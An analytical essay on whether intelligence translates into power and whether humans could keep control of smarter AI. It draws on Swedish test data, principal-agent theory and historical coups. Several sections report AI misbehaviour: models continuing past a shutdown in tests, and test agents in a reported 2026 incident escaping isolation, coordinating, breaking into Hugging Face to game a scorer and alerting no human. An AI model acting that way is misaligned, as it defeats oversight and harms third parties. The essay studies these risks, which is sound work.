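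Training produces some odd aims. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded when few dry tomatoes were visible, and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys when its developers wanted it to open chests. He thinks such failures tell us little about systems that have learned from vast amounts of text. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer, which is an improvement on the agent with the bucket, but it is weaker evidence about what a system will do when its task is going badly and a forbidden method might help.

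In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's aims are random. He imagines one called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and finds that she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. When she has more than two, however, she leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later.

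The last two work much like the example above. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of many others, she will probably wait, because today's prize would have to be better than all the others. If she keeps her desires, she can choose between two outcomes, but if she changes them, she will get a third. When the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3.

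But wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If her desires are random, she will usually prefer to play, because most of the possible plans begin that way. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Pursuing them can even hinder her goal. For example, if Sia's only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, pausing to develop advanced technology would delay her.

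Gallow may be underestimating how much plans have in common. Nearly all the best plans could begin with the same step, such as raising money, even if any two complete plans were equally likely to be the better one. In reply to critics, Gallow grants that a step that opens up more plans has an advantage, but says it also leaves more to chance, and he does not know which effect is larger. He also asks anyone who dislikes his way of picking desires at random to propose a better one. The request is fair, but nobody can meet it by reasoning alone, because the answer depends on what training does to real systems.

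### Tests with an off switch

Researchers have begun to test whether current AI systems resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which AI models worked through a series of questions. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next question would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models did, and the researchers concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate.

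*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that for twelve of the models, most of the results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether resistance in some situations means that future systems will resist when the result would be a catastrophe. A model that disables a shutdown during a quiz would not necessarily do so to keep harming people.

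The motive is also uncertain. A model that keeps going may be treating shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its questions, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. Or it may have conflicting instructions to finish the work and to allow the shutdown, and prioritize the wrong one. Counting how often models resist does not show which explanation is right. Either would be a problem for anyone trying to switch the system off, but a clearer instruction might fix only the second.

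### Agents that wanted a passing score

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI to investigate what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

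Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they looked for some other way to get a passing score. The main attraction of Hugging Face seems to have been the hope of learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The investigators used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives:

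| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by finding solutions or other agents' records. None of the listed motives resembles a wish to dominate. The agents gathered information and access because these might help with a test score or be useful later. These were small-scale instrumental goals, but pursuing them still damaged another company.

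LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their instructions allowed only one approach and warned that any other would fail. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, and this rarely stopped them. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. A few held back. One vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). None alerted a human. The agents' behaviour shows the weakness in Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because they could identify the rule and broke it anyway.

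LeCun is more convincing when he says that the isolation was badly designed. Better barriers might have prevented the episode. But the bad design explains only why the agents could get out, and a barrier has to be stronger if the system behind it has a reason to look for gaps.

The agents' attitude to their own survival also fits Bostrom's argument better than the Terminator story. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task or end their run, because the results might help the others. This would be surprising in agents with an evolved urge to survive, but it is less so in software agents with similar tasks, which can treat another agent's progress as almost as good as their own. OpenAI may also have trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, a simpler explanation that Wijk and colleagues mention but did not investigate.

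These findings warrant caution. AI models did much of the reading, including one that had taken part in the incident. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences it. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour. They found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer, but could not rule out having missed some.

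*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view from one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. LeCun has "zero concerns" about it. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that agents with no apparent interest in power will sometimes break rules and take what does not belong to them when an ordinary task gives them a reason to. It does not show how often this will happen, or whether agents would do the same if the harm were much greater.

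### What a missing urge rules out

Without an evolved urge to dominate, an AI has no obvious reason to resent orders, seek revenge or enjoy ruling others. It may stop seeking power once it is no longer useful. One of the July agents, which had been directing much of the others' work, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing useful for its task. An AI with a modest goal that it can complete may never need much power.

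An AI with no wish to dominate could still come into conflict with people over what it needs for some other aim. How serious the conflict becomes depends on what else the AI values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI might similarly want more computers, but not enough to kill anyone for them. The comparison is somewhat reassuring about extinction but less so about loss of control, because a country can care a little about its neighbours and still invade them.

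The risk also depends on what the system could gain. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most aims, but doubts that the claim helps much in predicting behaviour, because we often cannot tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney considers the prediction stronger for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A customer-service chatbot has little to gain from defying its owners, even if its aims are slightly wrong. A system that could defeat its owners might have a great deal to gain, even if it had no more wish to dominate than the chatbot.

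## Whether the cleverest people hold the most power

Most heads of government could not win a physics prize, and most winners of physics prizes govern nothing larger than a laboratory. The argument from human hierarchies starts from this. If rulers and billionaires are not the cleverest people, then intelligence is not what brings power, and a machine could be far cleverer than anyone without gaining any. (The other half of the argument, that clever staff obey less clever bosses, needs separate evidence.)

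*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) gives the fullest recent version. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas. Someone then asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But he writes that "the physicists are not running the world," so if intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people do not have the most of it.

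Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, can do a great deal because hundreds of millions of people accept the legitimacy of the US government, which gives him his authority. Patel argues that developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at such tasks has little to do with power. He does not deny that a machine could have Trump's skills and ambitions.

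The Stalin example is weaker because Stalin, like any dictator, succeeded in only one environment. The remark about physicists is more interesting because it is about the world rather than a definition. But a few famous rulers are a poor sample. One reader who replied to Patel pointed out that history happened only once, and that some other driven person could have led the Soviet Union. Another asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and argued that intelligence can matter a lot even if charisma, a taste for risk and the desire for power matter too. Someone else thought Trump would never have wanted to be president if his IQ were 30 points higher.

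### Chief executives and politicians

Sweden has some of the best data on this, because for decades its military tested nearly every man at about 18. The men took a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed them and rated traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. This was before the men had careers, so holding power cannot have raised their scores.

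*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) traced the later careers of 1.3 million of these men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion, in assets) had scored higher than 83% of men on the written test, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5%. They stood out more in the interview, where the median executive had scored higher than 92% of men.

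Patel suggests that extreme power might correlate even less with intelligence than with height, but this is not true of Swedish executives. The median head of a large company is taller than 74% of men, and his advantage on the written test is larger. Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive of any company. They gave the interview score a weight of 58%, the written test 31% and height 12%. By their estimate, a centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. Patel had heads of state in mind, though, and they hold more power than the head of a large Swedish company.

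On the three traits combined, the median large-company executive outranks 95% of men, which still leaves more than 60,000 men with a better combination. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the cleverest people may feel that the pay for running a large company does not make up for the pressure. That can't be the whole explanation, because a third of the men with better combinations had gone into management, with more than 100 of them in more junior management jobs for every head of a large company.

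Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient. "Necessary" is too strong for the written test alone, since 31% of the large-company executives had scored in the bottom three-quarters of the population. Owning a company can also make up for lower ability. Founders and heirs who ran family companies had scored about half a standard deviation lower on the written test than the heads of non-family companies.

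Politicians show a similar pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same military tests, which score men from 1 to 9. The average man scored 5.1 on the written test. Unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Members of parliament were about 0.84 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. Elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, by a gap 70% as large as the one between them and the population, so family background explains only part of their advantage.

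Scores rise with rank, then, but they do not follow power very closely. Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet the members of parliament score higher. Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with men in other occupations in 2011. (The politicians' averages are slightly lower here than in the pooled figures above, which cover several elections.)

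| Occupation | Written test (1–9) | Interview (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Patel could fairly cite this table in support of his view. Doctors are clearly the cleverest group in it, but they do not govern Sweden. Political scientists, who study government, outscore the people who govern, but they did no better than municipal councillors in the interview. However, the table contains no powerful group of average intelligence, since every group in it scored well above the population's 5.1 on the written test.

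### Whether the link weakens at the top

Income is only a rough stand-in for power, but researchers have much more data on it. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later earnings. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them, according to Fortune (2023), and the researchers thought that family resources or luck were more likely than ability to explain extreme success. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige among top professions, including judges, professors and members of parliament, were unrelated to cognitive ability.

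The Swedish pattern, which seems to support Patel strongly, does not hold in neighbouring countries. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Marko Terviö made the same comparison with Finnish conscripts. The Finnish and Swedish results were very similar for the lower 90% of earners. In the top tenth, Swedish scores levelled off, but Finnish scores rose more steeply with earnings than they did lower down the scale. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had scored in the highest of nine bands. That band was designed to hold about 4% of men, although more men reached it as scores rose over the years.

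Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a larger study by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. Many clever men earned very little, but hardly any top earners had very low scores.

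Nobody has explained why Sweden is different. Terviö wondered whether high earners there took more of their pay as capital income, or whether some future high earners had not tried very hard on the test, but he called the difference a mystery. It doesn't much affect the argument about power, because in all three countries the best-paid men are clever but many cleverer men earn less. Even in Finland, the average top earner scored at about the 80th percentile.

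Billionaires mostly get rich from what they own. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) found that, among Swedish men, a given difference in cognitive test scores went with a proportional difference in capital income almost three times as large as the difference in earnings from work. Much of this remained after they accounted for education, inheritance and parents' income. So intelligence has something to do with getting rich. But capital income also varies far more from person to person than earnings do, so the larger difference doesn't necessarily mean that test scores are more closely correlated with capital income. The study is also weak evidence about billionaires, because it looked at ordinary savers and investors.

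### Leaders who seem too clever

Beyond some point, more intelligence might even make it harder to lead. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader can be too clever for a group, and worked out what the best level should be. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains and tests the theory.

Simonton assumed that intelligence in the group follows a bell curve. People more than one standard deviation below the leader cannot follow what the leader says, and people above the leader are in a position to criticise. If the leader is z standard deviations above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of people below that level, then the share who can follow minus the share who can criticise is

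[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

A leader's net advantage is largest, at 19% of the group, when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. It falls to 11% for someone two standard deviations above the group. For someone three above, it falls to 2%, because hardly anyone understands them, even though nobody can criticise them.

To test this, Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and had IQ scores for 171 of them. About eight coworkers rated each manager. The theory predicted that managers with an IQ of about 124 would get the best ratings for good leadership. The ratings actually peaked at about 120 and were falling by 128.

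The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise. The managers' average IQ was 111, and if their scores followed a bell curve with the reported spread, only about ten of the 171 would have scored 128 or above. The researchers also expected bad leadership to show the opposite pattern, and it did not. The study also measured colleagues' opinions of the managers rather than their results. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ is less of a problem in a strategic role, where people judge a leader on meeting targets. Antonakis and colleagues mention a similar split in earlier research on US presidents, in which the more brilliant presidents generally performed better in office but the brightest had won their elections by the narrowest margins.

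Simonton's formula, taken literally, gives a superintelligence a net advantage of about zero, because nobody could understand what it said. But he assumes that leaders do not simplify what they say. A human speaking to a mixed audience has some reason not to simplify, since simple language can sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A chatbot talks to people one at a time and can explain the same plan differently to each. One reply to Patel describes a hypothetical election in which only one candidate can speak personally to every voter.

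### What a moderate correlation predicts

Intelligence could bring power without the most powerful people being the most intelligent, though both sides tend to assume otherwise. The two groups would match only if intelligence and power were almost perfectly correlated. A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, with 0 meaning no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Nobody has measured power across a whole population, so we will assume that it correlates with intelligence at 0.3.

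If intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, someone's expected position on one is 0.3 times their position on the other, in standard deviations. The most powerful person in a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power, so their expected intelligence is 0.3 × 4.9, or about 1.5 standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of about 122, and around 70,000 people in the same million are cleverer. Likewise, we should expect the cleverest person in the million to be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average in power, so about 7% of the population would have more power.

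If intelligence has a real but moderate effect on who gains power, we should expect rulers to be clever but not the cleverest, and we should not expect physicists to run the world. Patel's observation therefore counts only against a much stronger effect.

| Assumed correlation | Expected IQ of the most powerful person in a million | Expected rank in power of the cleverest person in a million |
|---|---|---|
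| 0 | 100 | 50th percentile |
| 0.17 | 112 | 80th percentile |
| 0.3 | 122 | 93rd percentile |
| 0.5 | 137 | 99th percentile |

The same calculation helps with the question about a president with an IQ of 70. At a correlation of 0.3, the IQ of the most powerful person still varies around 122 with a standard deviation of about 14 points. The chance that it is 70 or lower is about 1 in 7,000, compared with 1 in 44 for a randomly chosen person. (I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, one might add, because real traits need not follow a bell curve so far from the average.)

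Some published correlations are lower than the guess of 0.3. Dal Bó and colleagues report 0.17 between Swedish men's test scores and their earnings, but that is after removing the effects of age, education and industry, and intelligence affects earnings partly through education and industry. Antonakis and colleagues cite a review of many studies that also found 0.17, between leaders' intelligence and how effective they seem to others.

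The data on chief executives allow another rough check. The ratios that Adams and colleagues report imply about 145 heads of large companies among their 1.3 million men. If these were the 145 most powerful men in the sample, their power would average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. The executives' median score on the written test was about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation would be 0.95/3.9, or about 0.24. Some politicians and owners surely have more power than some of these executives, which would push the estimate up. These figures are imprecise, but they make 0.3 a plausible guess for a rich and stable democracy, though it might be quite wrong for Stalin's Soviet Union.

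### Clever groups and clever nations

Patel thinks intelligence does bring power, but to groups more than to individuals. He relies on the economist Garett Jones, who argued in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average test scores matter much more for its prosperity than a person's own score does for theirs. The proposed reason is that a person's intelligence also benefits others. People in cleverer societies save more and cooperate better, and together they can make things, such as computer chips, that no individual could. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. His talent brought him little power, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire.

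Patel notes that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with national success. This is weaker evidence for spillovers than it looks, because averaging alone raises correlations. Suppose test scores and success correlate at 0.3 among individuals, and nobody's intelligence benefits anyone else. Now put people into groups of 100 whose average scores differ from each other by about half a standard deviation. Good and bad luck largely cancel out within each group, so the correlation between the groups' average scores and average success is about 0.84. Evidence of spillovers would have to show that an extra point of average IQ is worth more to a group than the sum of what it is worth to the members separately. Jones argues for this, but the argument depends on the quality of the national data.

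Those data are poor. Much of the research uses tables of national IQ that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen began publishing in 2002. Where they had no test results for a country, as was often the case, they filled in a number from neighbouring countries, and some of their other figures came from small or unrepresentative samples. They put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010, using stated rules for which to include, and arrived at about 82. Even that number is hard to interpret, because a test designed in a rich country may not measure the same thing in people with little schooling.

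Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Richer countries can afford better food, health care and schools, which all raise test scores. In many countries average scores rose by several points per decade during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Scores on international school tests, which use better samples, also correlate with national income, but these tests measure what pupils have learned, which depends partly on how much a country can spend on teaching.

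The more modest claim that people achieve far more together than alone does not depend on the national IQ tables. Henrich's work on culture supports it without ranking countries. Patel concludes that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. One reader agreed about collectives but was not reassured, because an AI that can copy itself is already a collective.

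### Beyond the human range

These studies cover only humans, who all have similar brains and bodies, need sleep, and depend on other people for almost everything. One reader asked Patel whether comparing intelligence and power among humans was the right approach, and suggested comparing humans with lions instead. Studying which lions lead their prides wouldn't explain why humans have power over lions.

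This deserves to be taken seriously for a statistical reason. The correlation between intelligence and power depends on how much people differ in intelligence as well as on how much intelligence helps. In the example above, power is 0.3 times intelligence plus the effect of everything else, such as family, luck and ambition, which has a standard deviation of about 0.95. If intelligence varied ten times as widely, while everything else varied as before and each unit of intelligence helped just as much, the correlation would be 3/√(9 + 0.91), or about 0.95. A factor that explains 9% of the differences in power among people could therefore explain about 90% of them in a population that included much more capable minds.

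But it is a guess that each unit would help just as much, and IQ scores have no meaning that far out. The line might get steeper, as it does among top earners in Finland and Norway, or flatten, as it does in Sweden. It might even turn down, as with the managers. All these results come from within the human range, so we can't tell from them what happens far outside it. Claiming that a superintelligence would have no more power than a physicist is as bold an extrapolation as claiming that it would rule the world.

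Brilliant people often work for somebody else partly because they are usually less exceptional in the other traits that help someone become a chief executive. Among Swedish men, scores on the written test and in the interview correlate at only 0.34, and Terviö found 0.41 for similar tests in Finland. At the Swedish figure, we should expect the cleverest man in a million to be only about 1.7 standard deviations above average in the traits that the psychologists rated, which count for more than the written test in becoming a chief executive.

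An AI need not have the same mix of abilities. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that an AI with the right training data could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. Training on code is unlikely to teach political skill, but developers can also train the same system to negotiate or persuade. Whether they do depends on what customers will pay for, and many want help with selling and bargaining.

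## Whether a less intelligent boss can keep control of cleverer staff

Heads of government take advice from people who are cleverer or better informed than they are, and most do not expect these advisers to seize power. The other half of the argument from human hierarchies is that, even if intelligence brings some power, people already manage staff more intelligent than themselves, so perhaps they could manage more intelligent machines. That would cast doubt on the correction premise as well as the power premise, because people who can give a machine orders can also order it to stop.

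LeCun has made this argument for years. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote that political, business and military leaders often have smarter advisers, and asked why people would "feel threatened leading machines that are smarter than them". In *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, Dupré quotes this post and LeCun's prediction that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit". In another post, covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun accepted that AI will surpass humans in every domain but said that humans would stay on top, because people would design it to behave like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating" member of staff.

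LeCun has repeated the comparison since. At an Nvidia conference in 2025, he said of superintelligent systems, "We're going to be their boss," and added that he likes working with people smarter than himself, according to Entrepreneur's *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compared scientists and their AI systems to PhD advisers and their students. The adviser suggests a topic, and the student comes back with something interesting. LeCun noted that, unlike an AI system, a student is supposed to become independent eventually. He also said that talented researchers produce breakthroughs when you give them a very long leash and get out of their way. That may be a good way to run a laboratory, but it means that bosses often get the most out of clever staff when they supervise them least.

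LeCun's comparison is accurate about people. Swedish doctors outscore the members of parliament who set their budgets, and they do not rebel. But the gap between a boss and a clever adviser is much smaller than the one people worry about with AI. Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Nobody knows what "1000x smarter" would mean, but no boss has ever managed staff with so large an advantage. Whether the comparison still holds for a gap that large depends on why clever staff obey.

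### Why clever staff obey

A less intelligent boss can keep control of cleverer staff partly because they need the boss's authority and money. A treasury official can move billions, but only because a minister has approved the payment and the banks recognise the minister's authority. Without the job, the official has an ordinary person's savings. Today's AI systems are even more dependent, because they run on a company's computers with the permissions that the company grants. They receive no wages, but Carlier and Davidson suggest in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that computing power could play the same role, since an AI needs it to run. A system would no longer depend on the company if it could get computers elsewhere, by earning money, stealing passwords or persuading someone to help. Developers can make this harder by restricting the system's access, though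 this usually makes it less useful.

Bosses can also dismiss people. TechCentral.ie quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire." The equivalent for an AI is switching it off or retraining it. This works whether or not the AI minds, provided that people can still do it, and in tests some models have already carried on past a shutdown. Threatening an AI with shutdown or retraining is less effective. A program with many copies may care little about losing one, and a program that cares about its aim has a reason to hide misbehaviour that could lead to retraining. Dismissal also requires a replacement. A minister who sacks an adviser can hire one with different opinions and loyalties, but a company that switches off one copy of a model will probably start another copy of the same model.

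Colleagues, auditors and courts also help keep staff in check. An accountant who steals has to get past other people and risks prison. A court cannot imprison a program, but it can penalise the owner, which gives the owner a reason to watch the program. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management", Forlini reports. But watching may become too expensive. Catalini (2026) describes a widening gap between what AI agents can do and what humans can afford to verify.

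In some ways, though, developers can watch an AI more closely than any employer could watch a person. They can record everything it writes, including much of its reasoning, and test the same system with thousands of invented temptations before giving it a real job. Other AI systems can read most of these records. Developers can build in this part of the condition, but it depends on the tests resembling the job. It also depends on the monitors reporting what they find, and none of the July agents alerted a human.

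Most staff would not rob their employer even if they could get away with it, because they grew up among people, think stealing is wrong, and like at least some of their colleagues. Training can give an AI something similar, and current models can usually explain why a given crime would be wrong. The July agents could also identify the rule, but knowing it rarely stopped them from breaking it. Developers can teach an AI norms to some extent, but they cannot yet measure how reliably it will follow them when breaking them would help with its task.

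Finally, one person can do only so much. A disloyal general has to sleep, and needs accomplices who might talk. If each accomplice independently keeps the secret with a probability of 95%, a plot with 20 accomplices stays secret about 36% of the time, and a plot with 50 about 8% of the time. Copies of one AI are not independent, because they tend to make the same decision when they have the same information. In the extreme case, the chance stays at 95% however many copies take part. This is the condition that fails most clearly for AI. People could restore some of this protection by using models from several developers and keeping them apart, but OpenAI's agents did not stay apart as the company had intended.

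LeCun's examples work because none of these conditions requires the boss to be as clever as the staff. But the conditions keep the boss in control only if the staff can't easily get round them, and greater intelligence could help the staff do that.

### What economists know about clever agents

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Problems arise because the agent has different interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls the gap between what the principal intended and what happens "agency loss", and argues that the same theory fits AI agents. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) also draws on this theory and on the law about people who act on behalf of others.

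The economist Robin Hanson thinks the theory is reassuring. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* is a reply to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who fears that people will gradually lose control to systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want. According to Hanson, economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, unclear results and agents who can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents are harder to manage, other things being equal. Their models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, and even these agents usually extract only modest "agency rents", gains beyond what the principal would have to pay if nothing were hidden.

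Hanson asks us to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing more capable managers, and suspects the child would do better.

A simple model shows how a perfectly rational agent can be fairly harmless. Suppose that doing a job properly costs the agent effort worth $10, and that the boss catches a shirker with probability q and then pays nothing. At a wage of w, an honest worker gains w − 10, while a shirker expects (1 − q)w. Honest work is at least as attractive when w ≥ 10/q. If the boss catches every shirker, a wage of $10 is enough and the agent gets no rent, meaning pay above the $10 its effort is worth. If the boss catches half, the wage must be $20 and the rent is $10. If the boss catches one in ten, the wage must be $100 and the rent is $90.

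The agent in this model already calculates perfectly, so extra intelligence changes nothing as long as q stays the same. The boss can also refuse to hire anyone at $100, which limits the loss. But a cleverer agent might hide its actions better, which would lower q. Economists who use such a model have to choose q themselves. The assumption of perfect reasoning therefore covers only part of what people fear about a superintelligence.

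Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. One reader complained that they did not describe their search, so they may have missed some. Carlier and Davidson also found that conclusions in this field depend heavily on the details of each model, so a result about salespeople may not apply to anything else.

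More importantly, nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas people who worry about AI accidents fear actions that nobody has thought of. Carlier and Davidson cite Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine invents a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. No pay scheme would have prevented this, because nobody would have known to forbid it.

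Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts, which would be false if the police and the army could not restrain the AI. Carlier and Davidson expect that people would promptly notice AIs that broke their contracts and stop using them. This seems optimistic, since an AI that planned to break a contract would have a reason to honor it until people depended on the AI. Agency rents also do not measure all the harm an agent can do. If an agent spent its wages on a gun and shot the boss, the rent would be no higher than if it had spent them on something harmless.

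Hanson replied that one can dismiss any theory by complaining about its assumptions, and that real bosses are already unaware of much that their agents could do. He thinks economists would have had every reason to model this ignorance if it caused a large share of real agency problems. His point is fair for ordinary ignorance, such as a boss not knowing that a manager can make this year's results look better at next year's expense. It is less convincing for a gap in intelligence that no employer has ever faced, because economists had no such cases to explain. Carlier and Davidson think existing models provide little evidence either way, but that new ones could help estimate how much AI agents would be able to keep for themselves. Competition might hold that amount down, since AI systems are easy to copy.

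### Guards, regents and coups

In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson's example of the child monarch with two real ones. Edward V became king of England in 1483, at the age of twelve. Within three months his uncle and official protector had taken the throne as Richard III, and Edward was probably murdered. Athitayawong was king of Ayutthaya (in what is now Thailand) at the age of ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that Hanson's reassurance comes from studying business and depends on the institutions that punish an agent there for going too far.

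A reader objected that these examples are hand-picked. Adults have lost thrones to their advisers too, and if children lose them no more often, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser may not matter much. The reader gave no figures, and neither did Armstrong, who replied that he had mentioned child rulers mainly because Hanson did, and was using their overthrow as an example of a failure that economists rarely list.

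The political scientist Milan Svolik compiled data on dictators who held office between 1946 and 2008 (Svolik, 2012). Roughly two-thirds of them lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. So insiders, many of whom the dictators had presumably appointed, overthrew nearly half of all the dictators in the data.

This count is evidence against the idea that subordinates are naturally obedient, but it does not show that clever subordinates overthrow less clever bosses. Nothing in it suggests that the plotters were more intelligent than the dictators, and they mostly needed troops, access and each other's help. The generals of a stable democracy command far more firepower than most coup plotters ever did, yet they accept orders from politicians they may consider foolish, because they know that courts, voters and their own officers would oppose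 them if they refused. A dictator's allies often have no outside authority that would punish them for rebelling or protect them if the dictator turned on them.

LeCun's bosses mostly live in the first kind of country. AI companies are in the same position at present, because the police are much stronger than any AI system. If a system became too powerful for the police to restrain, its owners would be more like the dictator and would have to rely on its loyalty.

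Carlier and Davidson suggest that guards who kill their rulers are a closer comparison than the usual economic examples. A bodyguard, like an assassin, needs a weapon and access to the ruler. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard killed Pertinax, the Roman emperor it was supposed to protect, and auctioned his throne. An AI that runs a company's computer security is in a similar position, since it cannot do the job without the passwords. Many rulers have protected themselves by keeping rival forces that watch each other. Developers who use one AI to monitor another are trying something similar, and it works only if the rivals do not join forces.

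### A mother and her baby

Hinton thinks staff are the wrong comparison. He says we have only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun's bosses, if they count, are another example. But Hinton has in mind a much larger gap in intelligence than the one between a minister and an economist, and the less intelligent side rarely keeps control when the gap is that large.

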